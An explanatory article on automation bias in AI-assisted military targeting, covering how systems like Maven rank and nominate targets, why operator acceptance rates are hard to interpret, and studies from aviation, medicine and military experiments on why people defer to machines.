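# Automation bias in AI-assisted targeting: why operators accept a machine's ranking of whom or what to strike

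## What does an operator see when software ranks targets?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. It concerns armed forces because they now use software that searches sensor data for possible targets, then scores and ranks them, while a person formally decides on each strike. An operator who approves whatever comes up has in practice let the software pick the target, while one who distrusts it and rejects sound results leaves real threats unanswered. Researchers have found both habits in experiments.

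Software that ranks targets is usually called a decision-support system. It gathers data and recommends or ranks options, but a person formally makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack a target with no further human step. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a decision-support system: it takes in data of all kinds, generates information tailored to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates the steps that carry out a decision, shares its data with other users, and connects to older military systems so that nobody has to retype anything. Such a system does more than give advice, since it can show a person a target and also pass on the order to fire. Examples in *Beyond Targeting* include Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

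The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its origins to a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record*. In 2017 intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. The engineers of Project Maven, as it was then called, bet that image-recognition models could go through the footage and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Google worked on the project until 2018 and left after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and, by Stanley's count, over 50,000 a year later. It has also replaced other data-analysis systems; the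 Pentagon's AI chief put the number at "six, eight, ten", as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. In October Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that the Marines had opened it to every command.

### From a satellite image to an order to fire

Suppose an enemy howitzer stands at the edge of a wood. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written in mid-2023, gives a first-hand account of most of what happens next, from a targeting officer at the Army corps that adapted Maven for artillery.

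A satellite takes an image using either an ordinary optical sensor or radar, which works at night and through cloud. Satellite images are one of many inputs. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024, according to a count that CSIS takes from journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

A computer-vision model, trained on labelled pictures to recognise certain kinds of object, then scans the image. The corps had models for missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships, among others. When the model finds a match, known as a detection, a yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen, according to CSIS. Where the model finds no match, or where an object belongs to a class it was not trained to recognise, the user sees no box.

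Detection models of this kind typically give each match a confidence score, a number for how closely the pattern in the image resembles the class. Someone has to set a threshold, and the system lists only the candidates that score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real howitzers. The precision of the list is the share of its entries that are correctly labeled. A score of 0.9 for "towed artillery" means a nine-in-ten chance of a howitzer only if someone has tested the model under similar conditions and found that nine in ten detections with that score were right. Because the score reflects only appearance, a wreck or a good decoy can also get a perfect one.

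The boxed howitzer is a nomination, a possible target that the system puts forward for a person to review. Analysts accept or reject it, and their verdicts are also used to improve the model. The whole staff sees the detections in real time, so the imagery analyst and the artillery intelligence officer are looking at the same gun. They vet it against three documents the commander has already approved. The High Payoff Target List names the kinds of target whose loss would most help the commander's plan. The Target Selection Standards set how recent and precise a sighting must be, and the Attack Guidance Matrix sets out how and when to attack each kind of target.

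From there the howitzer goes to a part of Maven called Target Workbench, where it is placed in order of priority. A ranked queue lists nominations by machine score, and reviewers work through it from the top. It is hard to tell whether Target Workbench fits that description exactly, because the officer doesn't specify whether a person sets the order, a formula sets it, or a formula applies the commander's own list.

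The operator next moves a detection into a targeting workflow, which takes a few clicks. *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion piece by Bivens, quotes the commentary from Stanley's public demonstration of this step in March 2026: "left click, right click, left click". The software then generates courses of action, meaning ways to attack. Ranking clearly happens at this stage, since CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft, guns or missiles available for a strike. The operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

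The request then goes up the chain of command for approval, a process Maven also manages (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). Once a human approves, Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit. It can later store the damage assessment.

Airstrikes that planners prepare in advance take a longer road. The news site Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets it out in six steps, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*:

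1. A commander asks for options in a given scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A specialist, the "weaponeer", matches targets to munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for flying units.

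Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours of the standard 72-hour cycle for air operations. This work produces the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List, which staffs have lately put together mostly in Excel and PowerPoint. Ranked target lists are therefore older than AI, and officers have long worked from them. In this process, the operator may also see a database record with no fresh detection behind it, and the record's value then depends on when somebody last checked it.

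People write the priorities and standards, accept or reject detections, choose the weapon, give legal advice and approve the strike. But by the time the operator first sees the howitzer, the software has already searched the image and labelled and located the target. The operator likewise receives a finished short list of weapons. The division of work between people and software varies by task, and the degree of human oversight over the AI functions in the 2026 war with Iran remains unclear, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

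### Relying too much and too little

An analyst who sees the yellow box and confirms the howitzer without opening an available second image shows automation bias if the model's record does not justify that much trust. The howitzer may well be real, but the bias lies in skipping the check. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways see the danger particularly where a system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation and events move fast.

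Sometimes the software draws a box around the wrong object, such as a farm trailer with a long drawbar. If the battery fires on it, that is a commission error, which means acting on a wrong machine recommendation. An omission error is a failure to act, or to notice something, because the machine flagged nothing. For example, a second howitzer might stand forty metres from the first, visible to anyone who scans the picture, but the analyst moves on because it has no box. Staff can also miss a family in plain sight near the gun if no warning appears and nobody looks for civilians.

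Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, means rejecting sound machine advice or trusting it less than equally good human advice. For example, an officer might reject a correct detection from software but accept the same detection from a forward observer with an identical record of hits and misses.

The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Operators can't do this directly, because if they already knew which advice was right, they wouldn't need it. In practice, they have to learn where the model tends to fail and look harder there. Probasco found soldiers in the airborne corps who had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. An analyst with that experience might accept most of the algorithm's detections on a clear day and ask for a second source after snowfall.

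### A ranking also settles what comes first

In all of these examples, the reviewer makes a yes-or-no judgment about one box: whether it shows a howitzer. The reviewer can look at the image and disagree with the software. A ranking also indicates what to look at first and what can wait.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system (not Maven) that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, showing for each one a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of harm to civilians and civilian buildings. Suppose the list has 200 entries and the analysts have time to review only the top 60 during their shift. Even if they study all 60 carefully and reject every wrong one, the ranking has still determined which 140 candidates nobody reviews. This happens whether or not the ranking also affects the analysts' own judgement.

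A ranking can also be bad without containing a single false entry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system could learn, from badly chosen rewards in training, to rank low-value targets that are easy to confirm above important ones. The analysts could correctly confirm sixty trucks in a row and finish their shift without reaching the missile launchers at number 150. Rejecting bad nominations, a human reviewer's most obvious power, would not fix this. Somebody would have to look further down the list or ask why it is in that order.

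### What "a human decides" leaves open

In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Defense One also reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Both statements may accurately describe the procedure, but they leave open how carefully people review each target, because an approval looks the same in the log whether it follows an hour of study or a glance.

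The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems get little scrutiny because people wrongly assume that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. RUSI notes that several Western militaries ask for "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, but neither term specifies how much.

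Maven's defenders can reasonably argue that software could give people more time for judgement by gathering the data for them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it cites no measurement of the quality of those judgements. A commander could instead use the saved time to handle more targets or reduce staff, and most of the published figures concern speed, volume or staffing. Probasco reports that in exercises the airborne corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, where the older cell had more than 2,000. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets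 a day before large language models were added and 5,000 after. Stanley told Congress that targeting timelines had shrunk from days to seconds and, a page later, that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Those are different quantities, and neither measures how long a person spent looking at a target.

According to GZERO Media's summary, Manson thinks commanders do make the final decision, but the ability to cross-check the basis for it is weakening. Critics made much the same complaint at a Washington hearing in September, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

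How much judgment operators exercise probably varies a lot, even within one unit using one system. In an exercise in January 2023, the airborne corps showed that it could use Maven to complete the formal review for sensitive targets within two hours. Army leaders also hope that units using Maven will choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a cell of twenty people would have 72 seconds per decision, provided that they did nothing else and no decision needed two of them. That may be enough time for a howitzer in an open field, but a building whose use may have changed since the last database entry very likely needs more.

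## What does it show when operators accept two in five AI suggestions?

A system like Maven has to record analysts' verdicts on detections because they are used to improve the model. Dividing the number of approvals by the number of suggestions gives an acceptance rate, which is probably the easiest statistic to collect about human review. Suppose operators approve two in five suggestions. Some readers will conclude that operators check carefully, since they reject most suggestions, while others will conclude that a machine is choosing hundreds of targets and people are approving them with little scrutiny. No published source for the two-in-five figure has been found, so it is an assumption here and doesn't describe any particular system or experiment.

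### What goes into the count

A reported acceptance rate means little without a definition of "suggestion." Software makes one suggestion when it draws a yellow box around a howitzer and another when it proposes a gun to fire at it. An analyst who confirms the box agrees only that the object is a howitzer. An officer who approves the strike also accepts the weapon, the timing and the expected harm to civilians, and can refuse on any of those grounds without doubting the label. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces often hold back for moral, practical or operational reasons. A log in which operators rejected three in five suggestions may therefore reflect restraint more than distrust of the software.

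An acceptance rate of two in five can also include suggestions that nobody reviewed. If a team receives 1,000 suggestions, reviews 500 before the shift ends and approves 400, it has approved 80 percent of those it reviewed and 40 percent of all the suggestions. If the software records expired suggestions as "rejected", this team's log looks the same as that of a team that reviewed all 1,000 and rejected 600.

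The software's threshold for listing a candidate can also change the acceptance rate. Suppose the software lists 500 candidates and the operators approve 400 of them. Someone then lowers the threshold, which adds 500 weak candidates, and the operators reject every one. Their acceptance rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, although they treat the original 500 as before.

From here on, we assume the simplest case, in which each suggestion labels an object as a target and an operator reviews every suggestion and either accepts or rejects it.

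### Fifteen wrong approvals or 120

Write p for the share of suggestions that are correct, h for the share of correct suggestions that the operator accepts, and f for the share of wrong suggestions that the operator accepts. The acceptance rate a is then

a = p·h + (1 − p)·f

where p·h is the contribution of right approvals and (1 − p)·f that of wrong ones.

If 700 of 1,000 suggestions are correct, a selective operator who accepts 55 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones approves 385 + 15 = 400. An operator who can't tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, and accepts 40 percent of each, also approves 280 + 120 = 400.

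| Operator | Acceptance rate | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Correct suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective (h = 0.55, f = 0.05) | 40% | 385 | 15 | 315 |
| Coin-tossing (h = f = 0.40) | 40% | 280 | 120 | 420 |

About 96 percent of the selective operator's approvals are correct, compared with 70 percent of the coin-tosser's. The list was also 70 percent correct before review, so the coin-tosser shortened it without making it more accurate.

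More extreme cases than these two operators are possible. With p at 0.7, a 40 percent acceptance rate is compatible with no wrong approvals (h = 0.57, f = 0) and with 300 of them (h = 0.14, f = 1), because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. In a real operation, p is also uncertain, which makes three unknowns.

A 40 percent acceptance rate rules out an operator who approves every suggestion, but it doesn't prove scrutiny. The coin-tosser also rejects 600 suggestions, without judging any of them. An operator can even reach 40 percent by relying more heavily on the machine. Suppose the screen shows confidence scores and a tired analyst approves the 400 highest-scoring suggestions without opening an image. If the scores are good enough, the result could match the selective operator's exactly, with 385 right and 15 wrong. Judged by its errors, this is excellent review, but the analyst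 has only applied a second threshold to the machine's scores.

Whether 400 approvals suggest deference depends on how good the list was. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported figures from an early test in its coverage of Scarlet Dragon, a military targeting exercise. The algorithms alone had a precision of 44 percent, and human analysts about 85 percent. When the AI showed the analysts where to look, they exceeded 95 percent. The test is too old to indicate how current models perform, but it gives an idea of how low a list's precision can be.

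Suppose 440 of 1,000 suggestions are correct. An operator who accepted 40 percent of them, and was right about 95 percent of those, would approve 380 real targets and 20 false ones, and would miss 60 real ones. A perfect reviewer would accept 44 percent, which is close to this operator's rate. An operator who accepted 40 percent at random would approve, on average, 176 real targets and 224 false ones.

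If the machine is very accurate, the same acceptance rate looks more like algorithm aversion. When 980 of the 1,000 suggestions are correct, an operator who approves 400 rejects at least 580 correct ones.

A series of acceptance rates is more useful than a single one. The formula rearranges to a = f + p(h − f), so when the quality of the list changes, the rate should move by an amount that depends on how well the operator tells right suggestions from wrong ones. If snow cuts p from 0.7 to 0.4, the selective operator's rate falls from 40 to 25 percent, while the coin-tosser's stays at 40. This is a rough diagnostic at best, because it works only if h and f hold steady, and snow may well make the images harder for people to judge too.

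### What would the operator have decided alone?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) makes clear that whether accepting a suggestion is a sign of automation bias depends on how reliable the algorithm is. An analyst who would have marked the howitzer anyway has agreed with the software without being swayed by it.

Researchers can separate agreement from influence by recording an answer before they show the advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked West Point cadets to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with young civilians who had done the same task. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The switching rate is the share of cases in which they did.

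The researchers looked for errors in cases where the algorithm contradicted a participant's first answer. They kept only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and refusing a correct one as algorithm aversion. The civilians showed automation bias in 9 percent of trials.

The same test would help interpret the 400 approvals. If the operator would have approved 390 of them unaided, the machine has mostly saved search time. But if the number is only 250, the machine has changed 150 decisions, and someone should find out how many of those changes were for the worse. An ordinary targeting screen can't show which case is true, because the yellow box is already there when the operator first looks.

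An experiment with a deliberately unreliable AI shows how much agreement with a machine can differ from good judgement. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes how online volunteers played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. An "AI Mission Computer" proposed a landing path for a probe, with six charts on the path's safety. Participants first decided whether to go ahead or abort, then saw the computer's recommendation and made a final decision with no time limit. Some had received background information on satellites, dust storms and the craft's entry angle, while others went straight to the charts.

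The computer was always right for 90 of the participants. For another 90, it was right in 60 percent of the scenarios and failed in a particular kind of weather, which nobody had told them about. The ideal agreement rate for this second group was 60 percent, because a participant should accept every correct recommendation and reject every wrong one.

Before seeing the recommendation, participants already agreed with it 60 to 75 percent of the time if they lacked the background information and 55 to 70 percent if they had it. Those figures are close to the ideal, but they cannot reflect reliance on the recommendation because participants had not yet seen it. In the final decisions, agreement with correct recommendations rose towards 100 percent as participants had more background information. Agreement with wrong recommendations fell only towards 40 percent, when it should have been zero.

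An operator can agree with the computer at the ideal rate and still accept many of its wrong recommendations. By the formula, someone who accepts 40 percent of the wrong recommendations and 73 percent of the right ones agrees with the computer 60 percent of the time, which is the ideal figure. Similarly, the background information in the experiment had no statistically clear effect on final agreement overall, but it had a very clear effect in the scenarios where the computer was wrong. The researchers could find this only because they knew which scenarios those were.

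The participants were beginners working through ten scenarios, and the designers had made the errors detectable for beginners. A sensor model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the 40 percent is not an estimate of what trained analysts would do. The result is more useful as a warning about totals.

When there is no right answer to check against, randomising the advice provides a baseline. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task and an AI agent to work with. On each of four analytical choices, a coin flip set which of two defensible options the agent would favour. If the analysts had ignored the agent, they would have matched its preference half the time, but they matched it 86 percent of the time. Without the coin flip, that agreement might only have meant that the analysts and the agent had the same good habits.

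That is strong evidence of influence, though not of error, since both options were reasonable. It also comes from office work with an agent that argued its case, which is quite different from a box on a satellite image. Still, more than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, so asking operators whether they decided for themselves may not reveal the machine's influence. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the trial, the usual assumption is that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

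Human advice can serve as a baseline too. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, participants approved strikes more readily when a human officer recommended them than when a decision-support system did. If operators accepted 40 percent of a machine's suggestions and 55 percent of equally good ones from human officers, that would suggest algorithm aversion. If they accepted only 25 percent of the officers' suggestions, they would be favouring the machine. The comparison measures only how operators treat one source relative to the other, and they may trust human officers too much as well.

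### How much of the outcome comes from the person?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to put a number on the human contribution itself. Let Z be the outcome, meaning whether or not the force engages an object, and let Y be the machine's classification of it as a target or a non-target. In their model the human share is

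Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that almost always or almost never happens has an entropy close to 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows how the machine classified the object, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human share is 0 if the classification settles the outcome every time, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the classification makes no difference to the outcome, because all the uncertainty remains.

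Suppose the software scans 5,000 objects and lists 1,000 as targets, and operators approve 400 of those, or 40 percent. Nobody looks at the other 4,000, so nobody fires on them. Approvals make up 8 percent of all 5,000 objects, which gives an entropy of 0.402 bits. Within the list, the split is 40 to 60, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. Only a fifth of the objects are on the list, so the average uncertainty left after the software makes its list is 0.2 × 0.971, or 0.194 bits. The human share is 0.194 divided by 0.402, or about 48 percent.

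The selective operator and the coin-tosser both get 48 percent because the formula depends on how closely outcomes track the machine's classifications, not on whether the decisions were correct. The tired analyst who approved the 400 highest scores also gets 48 percent, as long as Y records only "target" or "non-target". But the general version of the model also uses the machine's analysis of each object, which would include the confidence scores. Those scores predict all of the tired analyst's decisions, so the analyst's share drops to 0. Applying ResQu to a real system would therefore require the confidence scores as well as the classifications.

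Douer and Meyer mainly used the model to calculate what an ideal operator would contribute. They gave the person and the machine each a sensitivity, a number for how well they can tell targets from lookalikes. The results depend heavily on the ratio between the two:

- When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the human share falls below 20 percent, and above three times it is close to 0.
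- When the two are equal, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are good at the task and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor.
- When the machine is three times as sensitive but the person weighs the possible errors very differently from its designers, the share can climb back to 40 or 50 percent.

A small human share is not necessarily a fault. A rational operator with a much better machine should accept its suggestions nearly always, and automation bias would mean accepting them even more often than that. But a small share is still a problem for anyone who relies on the promise that a human decides. Douer and Meyer argue that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because the operator may have full authority to refuse and still hardly affect what happens. In their calculation, it makes no difference whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only abort it.

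The calculation assumes a fully rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is, and it leaves out time pressure. It also assumes that the person and the machine use independent evidence, such as a photograph for one and a radio signal for the other. An analyst who checks a yellow box is usually looking at the same image the model scanned. A decoy that fools the model may also fool the analyst, so the analyst probably adds less than the calculation suggests.

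### What each mistake costs

Even a full set of error counts would not settle whether 40 percent is too high or too low. On the list with 700 correct suggestions, a more lenient colleague of the selective operator might accept 95 percent of the correct ones and 15 percent of the wrong ones. The colleague would approve 710 suggestions, 45 of them wrong, and reject 35 correct ones. The colleague would therefore make 30 more wrong approvals than the selective operator but miss 280 fewer targets. The selective operator's policy is better only if a wrong approval is more than about nine times as bad as a missed target.

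The same acceptance rate can be too cautious at one stage of the process and reckless at another, because the harm done by each kind of error varies. If a second analyst will check a box again, wrongly accepting it is probably not nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. For the final approval of a strike on a building, nine times seems far too low, since a mistake can kill a family and a missed target may turn up again tomorrow. The ratio changes again for a missile launcher that is about to fire, because missing it could also kill people.

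Time records would help a little, because an operator who approves a suggestion in three seconds has no time to open a second image. But if a suggestion stays on the screen for ninety seconds, the operator may not have spent that time reviewing it.

The hardest number to get in a real operation is the count of correct suggestions that operators rejected. If an operator approves a suggestion, a damage assessment after the strike may give some evidence of whether it was correct. But if an analyst mistakes a howitzer for a farm trailer and rejects the suggestion, there is no strike to assess, and the object's true identity usually stays unknown.

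A force could address this by sending random samples of approvals and rejections to a second team that has better imagery and doesn't know the original verdicts. For the selective operator, about 96 of every 100 approvals and 52 or 53 of every 100 rejections would be real targets. For the coin-tosser, about 70 of every 100 would be real in both groups. The force could then calculate p, h and f from those two proportions and the acceptance rate. It could not identify the analyst who copies the machine's scores this way. To do that, it would have to plant a few wrong suggestions with high scores in the queue and see who approved them.

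## Why do people follow a machine they could check?

A planted error can catch an analyst who copies the machine's scores, but it doesn't explain why the analyst copies them. The analyst may never have opened the second image, or may have opened it, seen what looked like a farm trailer, and accepted the yellow box anyway. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call failing to check weak automation bias, and accepting the machine's output despite contrary evidence strong automation bias. The two probably need different remedies, since a faster way to open the image would help the first analyst but not the second.

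On their account, contrary evidence must be available to the operator in both cases. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments plainly contradict it, but has simply been misled if nothing in the cockpit does.

Many of the experiments on why people follow a machine they could check come from aviation, where psychologists gave pilots and students automated aids rigged to fail.

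### The engine that was not on fire

The most quoted result comes from a flight simulator study. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews an engine emergency and compared two electronic checklists with the traditional paper one. As Jovchevski and colleagues retell it, the automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent did so even though other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With the paper checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

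It isn't clear whom these percentages describe. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the 75 percent as a share of crews, and there were probably very few crews. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) describe twelve crews from one airline who flew a four-leg trip in a NASA simulator. The study compared a paper checklist, an electronic one that made crews acknowledge every item, and an electronic one that sensed completed items and marked them off automatically. The percentages probably come from this simulation, since the two papers share two authors and the same mix of checklists. If the researchers split the crews evenly, four crews used each checklist, and 75 percent against 25 percent means three crews against one.

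A gap that small could be luck. Suppose four of the eight crews would have shut down the wrong engine with either checklist. Splitting the eight crews into two groups at random would still put three or four of those error-prone crews in the electronic group about 24 percent of the time. The study is useful as an early demonstration, but 75 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often pilots follow a faulty machine.

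Aviation Today also describes a simulation in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The engine warning display announced a fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would show up on five other indicators, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

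The people who followed the machine knew the rule and knew where to look, so ignorance of the machine's limits can't explain their choice. Their own answers also make it hard to believe that they had deliberately decided to act first and check later because a fire is dangerous.

### Looking takes effort

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who ran much of this research, think that people use a machine's alert or recommendation as a shortcut to avoid the work of searching for evidence and comparing it.

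*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how much checking people skip. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

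Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. The comparison shows that the aid caused most of these omission errors. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about 65 percent, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They could have avoided these commission errors just by glancing at another part of the same screen.

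The aid was still worth having, on average:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about eleven of the students' errors and caused about six. If the errors it caused had been nearly twice as harmful as the ones it prevented, it would have done more harm than good.

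If people follow a mistaken machine because they don't check other information, the bias should shrink when that information is put in front of them. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how often the computer and the gauges were right and whether the nearest airport was close. Choosing the computer's answer scored +1 and choosing the gauges' scored −1. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. Another 69 students faced a similar conflict over oil pressure in a car, and their average was −0.01.

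Skitka found two peaks in the engine scenario, at −0.33 and +0.33, and took them as a sign that some people lean towards gauges and others towards computers. But the peaks may come from students who weighed the evidence well and differed only when the two sources were equally reliable, as they were in 6 of the 18 versions. A student who always picked the more reliable source would score 6/18, or +0.33, by choosing the computer in every tie, and −0.33 by choosing the gauges.

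These results only partly support the effort explanation, because participants didn't have to look away from another task and were told the exact reliability of both sources, which an operator in the field rarely knows. The scenarios show that people can weigh a machine's output fairly when the contrary evidence is in front of them, but not that they always do.

### Treating the machine as the better expert

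A second explanation is that people trust the machine too much because they think it sees or reasons better than they do. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the overtrust account. They cite many works that regard overtrust as a primary cause, including reviews by Goddard and colleagues (2012) and Romeo and Conti (2025).

The results of Skitka's study of students give this account mixed support. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.59 for commission errors (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But on average the students estimated that the aid gave correct directives about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed most of its wrong directives, so underrating a machine evidently does not make people check it.

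Doubting the aid may help a little. Students who thought the aid gave wrong directives more often tended to make fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka's text draws the opposite conclusion, that those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the labels in the table don't fit that reading. The correlation is weak evidence at best, because it comes from 39 people who filled in a questionnaire after the flights.

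The two accounts may describe different situations. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, early work by Skitka's group found that a belief that computers are superior strongly predicted obedience when all the contrary data were easy to see, but mattered much less than attention when the data took more effort to find. So an analyst may leave the second image unopened to avoid the effort, while one who has opened it may still side with the machine out of trust.

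In medicine, people seem to follow wrong advice even when they look at the evidence themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with advice from a decision-support system. Wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the less experienced followed the advice more readily. Reading a mammogram means examining the image, so failure to look probably doesn't explain the errors. Nor does the study show that experience protects people in general, since Mosier's group found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

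Institutions can also defer to a machine, even when nobody has to decide in seconds. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches, relying on faulty accounting software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats this as a notable case of the bias, because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was wrong. Other motives may have mattered, and one researcher quoted in the paper blames a "gross failure of management" more than the technology.

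### What a good record does to attention

People also watch a machine less closely after it has worked well for a long time. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot, which steers but needs a driver who watches the road. He probably knew this as well as almost anyone, yet he wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with the system that he missed a few motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who had first used a capable system then trusted others that might be less capable.

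This habit can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose a model labels 1,000 objects and gets 100 of them wrong. The analyst has learned to expect mistakes and catches 80, so 20 get through. A better model gets only 40 wrong, but the analyst now sees so few mistakes that the checks become cursory, and catches only 16. This time 24 get through. In general, the number of uncaught errors is

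U = N · e · m

where N is the number of suggestions, e the machine's error rate and m the share of its errors that the person misses. In the example, e falls by 60 percent but m triples, from 0.2 to 0.6. The better model therefore leaves more errors for the battery to act on.

People may pay less attention to a model whose errors come all at once after a long perfect run than to one with the same average accuracy that makes a few mistakes every day. The daily mistakes give people a reason to keep checking, but a model that works perfectly until the first snowfall gives them no practice at catching errors. Skitka's experiment, in which the aid failed on 12 events out of 100, can't show how far attention drops when failures are much rarer.

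Some of this decline in checking is sensible. If a model errs once in 10,000 cases and a check takes ten minutes, checking everything would take nearly 1,700 hours for each error, which is worthwhile only if the error would do serious harm. The decline becomes a problem when people don't resume checking after conditions change.

### When checking is hard

The checks described so far took only a glance, but many others require skill, which people can lose when they rely on automation. In 2009, ice on an Air France jet over the Atlantic led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then flew the aircraft into a stall and never recovered, although a correct stall warning was sounding. Kahn and colleagues report two explanations. The cockpit produced so many alerts that the pilots could hardly work out what was happening, and years of dependable automation had left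 them with little practice in flying manually when something went wrong.

The crash is an imperfect example of automation bias, because the pilots failed to act when the machine was right. But it does show that people can be unable to use information that is available to them. Similarly, an analyst who has lost the habit of searching radar images without yellow boxes can open an image and may still be unable to use the evidence in it.

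Time pressure and a heavy workload make it harder to check a machine's output, but automation bias also appears in people who have only one task, such as looking for cancer in scans or interpreting a computer-read electrocardiogram, according to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review. Researchers long attributed the bias to divided attention, as when a pilot who is steering, talking to the tower and watching gauges hands something over to the machine. A lighter workload would probably help a targeting cell, but it would not remove the problem.

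In Skitka's study, the aid took over much of the monitoring, yet students who had it rated the job just as hard and steered no better than those without it. This weakens the common argument that a machine which handles routine work frees people for judgement, because the students did not visibly put any attention they saved into the main task.

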